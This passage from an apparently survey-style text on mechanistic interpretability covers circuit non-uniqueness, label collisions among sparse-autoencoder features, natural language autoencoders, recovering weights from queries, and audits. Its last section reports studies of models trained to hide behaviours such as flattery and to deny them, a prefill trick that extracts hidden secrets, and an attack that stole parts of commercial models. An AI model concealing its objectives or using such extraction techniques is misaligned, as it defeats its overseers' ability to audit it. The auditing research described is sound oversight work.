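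Makelov and colleagues also report the effect in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names in indirect object identification, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. Wu and colleagues reply that the search failed, because the IIA of these directions was between 0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, the change in the gap between the scores of the two names. An intervention can narrow this gap considerably while rarely changing which name scores higher. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the toy example, but the toy example is enough to show that a perfect swap does not prove that the network normally uses the direction being swapped.

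Whether this matters depends on the purpose. In the copying network, an auditor can read x from the direction (1, 1, 0) and control the output by changing the activation along it. But a developer could delete the first two neurons, and the auditor's direction with them, without affecting any output.

Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the order of the names in GPT-2's residual stream, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write and read it. Such experiments can distinguish the third neuron from the misleading direction because they trace the route that information takes in an ordinary run.

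### Ways to narrow the choice

Placing more requirements on an explanation doesn't always resolve this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which an input X is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Each node reproduces the output perfectly when the other is removed. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is the explanation, because {A} and {B} are the same size and exchanging them leaves the network unchanged.

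More interventions help. If X is 0 and the auditor sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0, so she can reject it, and the matching test on B rules out {A}. Only {A, B} passes both tests. Adding tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so this strategy is safe, although it may take a lot of work. Exchanging A and B is an automorphism, so the auditor can identify the pair, but no intervention can give her a name for A that does not also fit B.

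The direction of an intervention also matters. Setting A to 0 while X is 1 has no effect because B compensates, so an auditor who only disables nodes would miss both. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 reveals A. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the reverse for networks that need all of their components at once, where disabling any one component is revealing but restoring only one is not.

Requiring a closer match to the model's behaviour also narrows the choice of circuits in GPT-2. When Chen and colleagues used a pruning method that required only the correct name, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections, compared with 34% when the circuits had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. A third option is to require stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce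 a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees against this.

Some researchers would rather combine different kinds of evidence than tighten one criterion. Hu and colleagues distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. In an example they mention, suddenly switching off a brain region that zebra finches use in singing stops the song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it, so the sudden effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which intermediate quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. In the four-neuron XOR network, the claim that P and Q compute the answer predicts that the answer for (1, 0) should depend entirely on P and Q, but a single swap shows that it doesn't.

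Other differences between explanations may be harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) counts two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, Sun and Toneva alter parts of each model that do not affect the task, then test whether the two models' internal vectors are as similar to each other as those of altered versions of a single model. They tried this on transformers they programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models that sorted the list in different ways had an average similarity score of 0.43, where 1 means indistinguishable. Models that sorted the list scored 0.01 when compared with models that counted.

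On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. An auditor can use this approach to learn that two models probably work in the same way without having to describe how. But it identifies a kind of algorithm, not a component, so she could not tell a colleague which neuron to look at.

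The most permissive reply is the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues rely partly on this view to defend their method. The paper on dead salmons is also sympathetic to it, but adds the condition that researchers must first state which interventions they want to predict, what kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they measure error. Which explanations fit best is then a matter of fact, and if several fit equally well, the researchers should report all of them. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can also accept this advice, since she too needs evidence that singles that algorithm out.

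### Which purposes need a unique answer

An auditor who only wants to change a model's behaviour does not need to identify a unique component. If patching either of two groups of neurons makes the model answer "Simba", she can use either, provided she tests for side effects. She also does not need a unique explanation to predict behaviour, as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions for the cases she cares about, though their predictions may differ for new cases. For example, the circuits {P, Q} and {R, S} give identical answers on normal inputs but imply different results if someone removes P.

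To show that a developer has removed an ability, the auditor needs a complete list of the components that can produce it. Deleting P and Q from the four-neuron network leaves every answer unchanged, because R and S then produce the answers. An auditor who had found only one perfect circuit would wrongly believe that deleting it removed the ability, even if she knew it was the smallest such circuit.

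A claim about "the mechanism behind this refusal" or "the feature we agreed to monitor" requires that there be only one such mechanism or feature. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the case where a developer files such an explanation with a regulator. Different but defensible choices of analysis led to different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. A regulator who received only one circuit would not know that another analyst could have filed a conflicting one. The developer could instead file the whole set, or make the weaker claim that this circuit is sufficient under the stated tests.

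Two auditors who need to find the same component also need a description that fits only one, apart from differences they have agreed to ignore. In the two-neuron network, "the neuron whose swaps act like swaps of AND" picks out the same neuron for both auditors if they use the same inputs and simple thresholds. But an auditor who allows any alignment map can find AND in a layer that only copies the inputs. The description must therefore specify the allowed maps and interventions, just as the name of a latent must specify its dictionary.

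## Do labels in ordinary language pick out one feature?

Auditors usually give a feature a short label, such as "plural nouns", rather than list the maps and interventions that identify it. A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model normally writes the labels.

### How automatic labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published an open-source labelling system with three steps:

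1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a language model, and check how well it predicts the latent's activity.

The second step costs about $200 per million latents. One latent was active on "will return to", "forced to retreat" and "regression". The system described it as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

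The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activity, the labels were often too narrow to fit the other passages. When they sampled passages evenly, from strong to weak activity, some labels became too broad to be useful.

There are several ways to do the third step:

| Score | What the scoring model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is on each token |
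| Detection | Decide whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent |

A label that names the right word but misses the context it needs can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection.

### True of a feature, or true only of it

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, so texts written to fit the label did not activate it. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Their tests check whether texts written from a label activate the feature, and whether the feature's strongest activity is specific to the labelled concept.

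These tests compare a label with one feature at a time. A label can pass them and still be true of other features, in which case it describes the feature without identifying it.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their automatic labels across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee", but they are active on different parts of the same text and have different effects on the model's output. The one in layer 29 responds to the token "coff", which is also the start of "coffin".

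Different labels don't always distinguish latents either. Layer 18 has five coffee latents, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should activate that latent in particular. Only two of the five latents responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

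### Measuring collisions

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls it a descriptive collision when several features have the same label. A feature's collision cluster is the set of all features with its label, including the feature itself.

McCann measures how far labels narrow the choice in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to pick one of them. The descriptive resolution of a set of labels is the number of bits they supply on average:

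log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

The sum has one term for each label. Suppose that eight features have four labels:

| Label | Features with it | Bits still needed | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plural nouns | 4 | 2 | 4/8 × 2 = 1 |
| singular nouns | 2 | 1 | 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 |
| past-tense verbs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| names of cities | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Picking one of eight features takes 3 bits. On average, 1.25 bits remain open after reading the label, so the labels resolve 1.75.

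McCann applied this measure to 722 latents from Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b that experts had labeled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. Identifying one of the 722 latents takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provided 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

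McCann also reports a mean cluster size of 3.07, which is the number of latents per label (722 ÷ 235). More than half of the labels apply to only one latent, but most latents are in the large clusters, so the average latent is in a much larger cluster than 3.07. In the example with eight features, there are two features per label, but the average feature is in a cluster of (4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 8 = 2.75. The same calculation for McCann's data gives a cluster of about 22.

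The totals may be slightly off. McCann counts 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which would make 746, not 722.

### How far the result reaches

The 722 latents are not a random sample. *Sparse Feature Circuits* studied subject-verb agreement and a classifier that relied on gender, so plural nouns and pronouns are probably much more common in this collection than in a whole dictionary. The experts also wrote the labels to understand those circuits, which did not require them to tell all the plural-noun latents apart. But labelling the rest of the dictionaries in the same way could only enlarge the existing clusters.

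Combining the two models makes little difference. The labels provide 61.8% of the bits needed to identify a latent within Gemma and 80.9% within Pythia. These percentages imply that knowing which model a latent comes from would provide only about 0.15 of the 2.85 bits the labels leave unresolved.

Knowing the layer helps more, and an auditor would normally report it. Of the 106 labels shared by more than one latent, 60 appear in at least two layers, so adding the layer would at least partly separate those latents. It would not help with the other 46. For example, ten latents labeled "she" are all in the same component of the same layer. The "plural nouns" latents cover 18 combinations of layer and component, so at least one combination has six or more of them.

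McCann counted two labels as the same only if they matched exactly, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) counted as different labels, although a reader might not be able to tell which latents belong to which. The comparison also left out the notes that the experts added to 70 latents, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", some of which would distinguish latents with the same label.

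McCann expects automatic labels to collide even more often, but did not measure this. Exact matches may be less common among automatic labels, since only three of the more than 150 coffee latents were reported to have identical labels. But the five labels in layer 18 are all different and still fail to distinguish their latents, a problem that counting identical labels would miss.

### Why a good score does not reveal a rival

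Suppose latent f is active on plural nouns for people and latent g on plural nouns for objects, and both have the label "plural nouns". An auditor tests f on "farmers" and "voters", which activate it, and on "quickly" and "slept", which don't. The label predicts all four results correctly. She then tests g on "tables", "engines", "quickly" and "slept", and the label again predicts all four correctly.

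The score for f depends only on f's label and f's activity, so it can't show that g has the same label. McCann proves a narrow version of this point, that two features with the same label and the same activity on the test texts must get the same score. No label could separate such features by their activity on those texts. The example of f and g is more useful because a better label could separate them and the score doesn't show that one is needed.

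Testing a label on carefully chosen texts where the latent is inactive can show that the label is too broad. If the test for f had included "tables", the label would have led to a wrong prediction that f was active there. But each latent is active on very few tokens, so a random selection of passages where one latent is inactive may contain nothing that activates the latent most easily confused with it.

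McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, chooses the texts with the rivals in mind:

1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of f. The overlap between two features is the number of texts that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each rival g, collect pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f.
3. Give f's label to a language model and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
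4. Count how often it gives the higher probability to the text that activates f.

For the pair "farmers" and "tables", the label "plural nouns" gives no reason to prefer either word, so its score over many such pairs would be about 0.5, the same as guessing. "Plural nouns for people" would score close to 1. McCann estimates that this test, with eight rivals and four pairs for each, costs about 32 times as much as a detection score.

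McCann has not yet tried the method with a language model as judge, and the result may depend on the choice of rivals. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to compare.

McCann also suggests an easier correction, which divides the detection score by the size of the collision cluster. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.95 ÷ 101, or about 0.009. But changing the labels to "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on would restore the full score without telling a reader anything new about the latents. Descriptive resolution has the same weakness, because serial numbers resolve every bit without describing the latents.

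Researchers still publish label scores without any comparison to rivals. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested each label on four passages that activated the feature and four that did not. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on unseen examples as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they require difficult counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

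### How much information a label must carry

Giving each of N features its own label requires at least N labels, so a label must carry log₂ N bits on average when all the features are equally likely.

| Latents in the dictionary | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 14 |
| 262,144 | 18 |
| 34 million | 25 |

The last row is the size of the largest dictionary that Anthropic trained for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. If its labels came from a list of 10,000 phrases, each phrase would apply to 3,400 latents on average. Even accurate labels could supply at most log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, which is at least 11.7 bits too few to identify a single latent.

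A label would need about 11 words to pick out one of 34 million latents, if each word resolved as much as in the expert labels in McCann's collection. Those labels average 2.98 words and resolve 6.65 bits, or about 2.2 bits per word, and picking out one of 34 million latents takes about 25 bits. The estimate is rough, because longer labels tend to repeat information and no label in that collection needed to supply more than 9.5 bits. Three words could be enough in principle, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, but hardly any of these would be both meaningful and true of a given latent.

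A label that carries enough information can still fail if two auditors would choose different labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label a latent from its direction, without example texts. They then asked another model whether each new label agreed with an existing one based on examples. With their main model, the labels agreed for 56% of latents in a sample chosen for the quality of the existing labels. Some disagreements may be due to errors in the existing labels. Agreement also doesn't show that a label picks out one latent, because two methods could both produce "plural nouns" for all 101 latents in a cluster.

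### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

Labels based on input texts are a poor fit for some features. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9b that makes the model produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, except that such words are likely to come next. A label based on the latent's effect on output, such as "promotes words about reputation", is much easier to write and check.

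To score a description of this kind, researchers generate text with and without the latent switched on, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the description after reading the altered text than after reading the unaltered text. Comparisons must use the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can force the model under study to repeat one thing, which is trivial to describe.

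Puri and colleagues calculate their score from the share of outputs that contain the labelled concept. If 20% contain the concept when the feature is set to zero and 60% contain it at the most effective setting, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Several latents can share an output label too. In McCann's data, 25 latents are labelled "promotes singular verbs" and 18 "promotes plural verbs". But a description of both input and output can separate latents that neither part would separate alone. In some of their notes on "plural nouns" latents, the experts mention that the latents predict particular forms such as "are" and "were". If half the latents in a cluster promoted "are" and the other half "were", adding this to the label would give one more bit of information about which latent it refers to. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system that writes an input description,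 an output description and an account of how the two are connected, and scores each separately.

A latent's effect on the output may depend on how strongly it is activated. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the opening "My favorite sport is" and increased the activity of a latent for tennis. The model normally continued with baseball. It switched to soccer at strength 1 and wrote about tennis only at strength 2. An auditor who describes a latent by its effect on the output therefore has to report both the strength and the prompt.

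### Turning activations into text

A label summarises a latent's behaviour across many texts, but another approach describes one activation vector at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used two copies of a language model to do this. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from this text alone.

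Before the main training, both models learn from summaries of ordinary documents, which keeps the texts readable. The main training then adjusts both models to make the reconstructed vector as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The texts seem to carry this information mainly through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which would be surprising if the verbaliser were using a code. Cutting them to two or three sentences made the reconstruction substantially worse, which fits the point about bits, since a short text can hold less detail.

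The texts can also reveal information that the model fails to report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B was asked to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read texts generated from its activations than when it read the documents themselves. But thousands of documents share an age group or a period, so success on this test does not show that a text fits only one activation.

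Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that the text is true. Suppose a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a false one about the reader's social class might not change the score.

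Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report evidence that fits this worry, since their texts often contain false details. One text about Korean history included a source that does not appear in the original passage. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related topic helped more than unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers could check only claims about the input, because they had no record of the model's internal reasoning to compare the others with. They advise readers to look for recurring themes and to confirm them by other methods.

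However, a text can allow a good reconstruction without identifying the activation, so Šekrst and Geld concede too much when they treat the first as the second. Suppose there are four equally common activations, (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the text gives only the first coordinate. The best reconstructions are (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5), with an average squared error of 0.25. The total variance is 25.25, so the reconstruction accounts for 99% of the variation. But each text fits two activations, which leaves one of the two bits undetermined. A better test of identification would be whether the reconstruction is closer to its own activation than to similar ones.

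A text that identifies an activation describes everything in the vector at one position, so it does not name a single component. Differences between vectors can help. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the generated description of the activation to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions and subtracted one from the other. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activation removed the rabbit ending about half the time, and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". An auditor could use two texts to specify a direction to a colleague, as long as they both had the same reconstructor.

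*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the reverse process, using the verbaliser to describe a difference between vectors. Researchers had trained several models to conceal a secret word. When they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, the verbaliser's descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. Here too, the text describes what changed between the models but does not identify the latent or neuron responsible.

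*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as an adapted copy of the model that answers questions about activations. An auditor could ask it directly about the property that separates two candidates. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, simple changes in the wording of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes confidently made up answers.

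### Concepts without a word

All these methods describe features in existing words, but a network may track something that people have never named. Often a phrase can describe a feature when no single word does. For example, "under one's belt" describes the feature in *FADE* well, though English has no single word for it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method for concepts that take several tokens to write. It turns each candidate phrase into a direction and compares that direction with the activation. This can identify the best candidate, but it can't find the right description unless that description is among the candidates.

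Another option is to invent a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and language models have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. As a demonstration, the researchers trained a new word that controls the length of a model's answers. The word works as an instruction to the model, but it does not show an auditor which component represents the concept.

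A new word also needs a definition before anyone else can use it. If no existing phrase fits, an auditor can define the word by example. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, 64 of the 16,384 latents are active on each token. If she defines "glim" as the latent that is active on a certain token in a certain sentence, she narrows the candidates to 64. This resolves 8 of the 14 bits needed to identify one latent, which is more than the average expert label resolves in McCann's collection.

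If latents were active independently and equally often, each of the other 63 would have a 1 in 256 chance of also being active on a second example, so an average of only 0.25 of them would match both examples. Real latents are not independent, because those with related meanings tend to be active on the same words. The near-identical plural latents 134 and 829 in Pythia-70m would probably both fit a long list of examples. A colleague who finds the latent from the examples may still be unable to predict which new texts will activate it.

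## What an auditor's access allows, and naming by pointing

Two auditors can share an invented word such as "glim" only if both can see which latents are active. With less access they need other kinds of names, and they may have no way to name some components. An auditor can describe a component only in terms of what she can observe, much as a logician can describe an object only in terms of the chosen relations.

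### Five levels of access

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) notes that outside auditors can generally examine unreleased models only by sending them queries. Broader access adds output probabilities, then activations, then weights, and finally the training data or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

| Access | What the auditor can describe | What she cannot tell apart |
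| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries that return text | How the model tends to answer | Models whose answers rarely differ |
| Queries that return probabilities | The function from inputs to outputs | Networks that compute the same function with different weights |
| Activations | Which inputs activate a component, and how strongly | Components that are always equally active |
| Weights | How each component connects to the others | Exact duplicates |
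| Weights with training data or checkpoints | How a component changed during training | Duplicates with the same history |

In the network whose sum neuron has two parts, with output weights of 1.5 and 0.5, an auditor who sees only the outputs cannot tell that there are two parts. An auditor who can read the activations sees two neurons but can't tell them apart without also reading the weights or changing the activations. Changing the activations works because switching off the first part has three times the effect of switching off the second.

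If the two parts are exact duplicates, an auditor can't use the weights to tell them apart either, but might be able to use an earlier checkpoint. For example, if the parts became identical only when a developer rounded the weights for release, an auditor with the unrounded checkpoint can still tell which was which.

The first two levels differ mainly in how many queries the auditor needs. An auditor who sees only sampled answers can estimate their probabilities by repeating the question, but she needs about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 0.1% to within roughly a tenth of its value.

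### What queries can recover

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU network's outputs often determine its number of layers, its number of neurons, and all its hidden weights and biases, except for the order and scale of the neurons.

The auditor's evidence is the bends in the output where neurons switch on or off. In the network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the slope of the output changes by (2, 2) across the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. This change is the first neuron's input weights, (1, 1), times its output weight, 2, and rescaling the neuron doesn't alter that product. In deeper networks, the line where a later neuron switches on or off bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's line, which shows which neuron is in the earlier layer.

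The theorem requires the output to bend whenever a neuron switches on or off, and the boundaries of any two connected neurons to cross somewhere. The network ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), which has a hidden symmetry, fails the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, there are exceptions, which occupy zero volume in the space of weights. In their experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

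For several years, other researchers could rarely recover weights past the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained to classify small images. On 73% of the input space, the recovered network's output differed from the original's by at most 0.036%. They needed to know the architecture, choose any numerical input, and see the raw output in 64-bit precision.

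Attention heads are partly recoverable too. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied a single attention layer that returns one exact number per query. They proved that an auditor can recover each head's query-key product and the vector that determines what the head contributes to the output. The auditor cannot recover the separate query and key matrices or the order of the heads. Two heads with the same query-key product are indistinguishable from a single head, because they attend to the same tokens and only the sum of their contributions reaches the output. For a layer with 12 heads and 768-dimensional inputs, the sizes in the smallest GPT-2, the method needs about 28 million queries.

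An auditor who can see activations has an easier task. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that one fixed set of test inputs can identify typical stacks of attention layers when the output of every layer is visible.

Commercial language models are much harder to recover. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that these models accept only tokens as input, give outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network earlier methods had recovered. The models also contain attention and normalisation, which those methods could not handle. Carlini and colleagues still recovered the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width of the final vector. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces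 to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

Two models with identical predictions can also differ by a linear transformation, so the same limits apply here. An auditor with the recovered matrix can name the direction from "is" to "are" but can't measure the angles between directions.

An auditor who knows something about the architecture can determine more. Many models rescale the final vector to a fixed length, which rules out most linear transformations. For example, the map from (u, v) to (u + v, v) keeps (1, 0) at length 1 but stretches (0, 1) to length 1.41. Carlini and colleagues showed that this leaves only a rotation undetermined, and Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, confirmed it on a small artificial model. The auditor can report the angles between vectors, because rotations preserve them. She cannot determine the rotation itself, because it changes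 no output.

Khilar also looked at the layer below, whose inputs in this model filled only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 87.5% of the numbers in its first weight matrix could change without affecting any output. Khilar chose these dimensions to make the point, and a real model may use more of its space. But the example explains part of the contrast with ReLU networks, where the auditor could choose any numerical input and so test every direction.

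### Naming by address

An auditor with the weights can name a feature by pointing to it. An address such as "Pythia-70m, seed 1, step 143,000, layer 3, neuron 117" gives a checkpoint, a layer and an index. It works like a parameter in logic. It can also be short, since eight digits are enough to number 34 million latents, far fewer characters than a label would need.

An address doesn't describe what a component does, so an auditor can't use it to check that she has found the right one. If a developer reorders the neurons in a layer, "neuron 117" will refer to a different neuron, and no test of the model's behaviour would reveal the change. If the address included a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file, she could detect that the file had changed. But a harmless edit also changes the fingerprint, so she couldn't use it to determine whether neuron 117 still had the same role.

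A latent's address also depends on its dictionary. If someone retrains the dictionary with a new seed, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, the old index numbers no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

### Naming by anchor

Another way to point is to publish some inputs and a procedure that turns them into a direction. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Choose two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as sentences with plural and singular subjects.
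2. Run the model on them and record its activation vectors at a stated layer and token position.
3. Subtract the average vector of one set from that of the other.

In the network that chooses between "is" and "are", "dogs" produces the activation vector (1, 0) and "dog" produces (0, 1), so the anchor "dogs minus dog" names the direction (1, −1). If the developer swaps the two neurons, the same procedure gives (−1, 1), which is the corresponding direction in the new order, so the published name still works. It also still works if the developer rotates a residual stream.

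Because the procedure is arithmetic, two auditors with the same model and the same texts will get the same direction, but it may not isolate the feature they meant to find. If the plural sentences also happen to be longer, the direction mixes grammatical number with sentence length. The procedure will even produce a direction from two sets of texts chosen at random.

An anchor can also miss information that is present. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an auditor contrasts the cases where exactly one input is 1 with the cases where the inputs are equal. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the average of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference is zero even though the layer contains everything needed to tell the two groups apart. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a language model can similarly contain a concept in a non-linear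 form, and adding the difference between the averages then fails to steer the output towards that concept.

### What survives fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning normally leaves every neuron in its place, so an old address still refers to the same neuron, but that neuron's role may have changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a favourable case, in which an SAE's index numbers mostly remained useful after fine-tuning. The SAE was trained on the original CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and still accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the activations of two fine-tuned versions. The original model had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner, and one fine-tuned version corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" latent and weakening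 the "schooner" latent. But the researchers had penalised both versions for moving away from the original, so ordinary fine-tuning might make the original SAE less useful.

Evidence from longer training is mixed. McCann took an SAE from a small bracket-processing transformer at step 30,000 and applied it unchanged at step 58,000, where it still accounted for 90% to 95% of the variation. His Pythia-70m SAE failed when he moved it between distant checkpoints. The two tests used different models and different stretches of training, so they don't show how quickly a saved SAE goes out of date.

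McCann computed each direction from contrasting sentences in only one Pythia model, then tried and failed to move it to others. An auditor who uses an anchor as a name would instead run the sentences through each new model and compute a new direction there. McCann's results therefore don't show that anchors in this sense fail, and his experiment did not test whether a direction computed this way has the same role in the new model.

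A direction can also persist after it has lost its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) derived directions from contrasting prompts and built them into a model's weights to change its behaviour. The subtitle gives the result as "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal". An auditor who only confirmed that such an edit was still in the weights could therefore be wrong about the model's behaviour. She would have to retest the direction's effect after each update.

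Fine-tuning gives an auditor who has both versions of the model one new anchor, the average difference between their activations on the same ordinary texts. She doesn't have to guess what to contrast. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, computed such differences over 10,000 web passages and translated the resulting vectors into tokens. A model scored 100% if none of the tokens hinted at what fine-tuning had taught it. Models that had learned a quirk about baking cakes from synthetic documents scored about 75% to 78%, so the tokens revealed some of what they had learned. But an auditor who uses this anchor names the combined effect of everything that changed on those texts, which may involve many features.

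### Audits with and without access to internals

Several research teams have tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They train a hidden trait into a model and count how often an auditor finds it with different tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an early exercise run by Marks and colleagues in 2025.

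Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. The agent could make ten guesses in each run.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation. The three best tools, which needed no access to internals, used a second model to generate many varied prompts and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, these tools lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on average.

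Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods. They trained models to know a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. Information from these models' activations helped a small auditing model guess the secret. But in two of three settings, writing words like "My secret is" as the start of the trained model's answer worked more than 90% of the time.

Results like these depend on how much the model's own outputs reveal. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 720 models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule about ten facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, access to internals did not help. Otherwise,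 methods that estimate how strongly each fact influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool adds about the model's decision on a new input, once the auditor has the earlier decisions and any explanation. If I is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the best possible accuracy rises by at most

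√(I/2).

Going from 50% to 100% would thus require at least half a nat. An auditor who could query every input would already know every decision, so the value of I would be zero. In exercises about behaviour alone, access to internals can therefore only make up for too few queries or poorly chosen ones.

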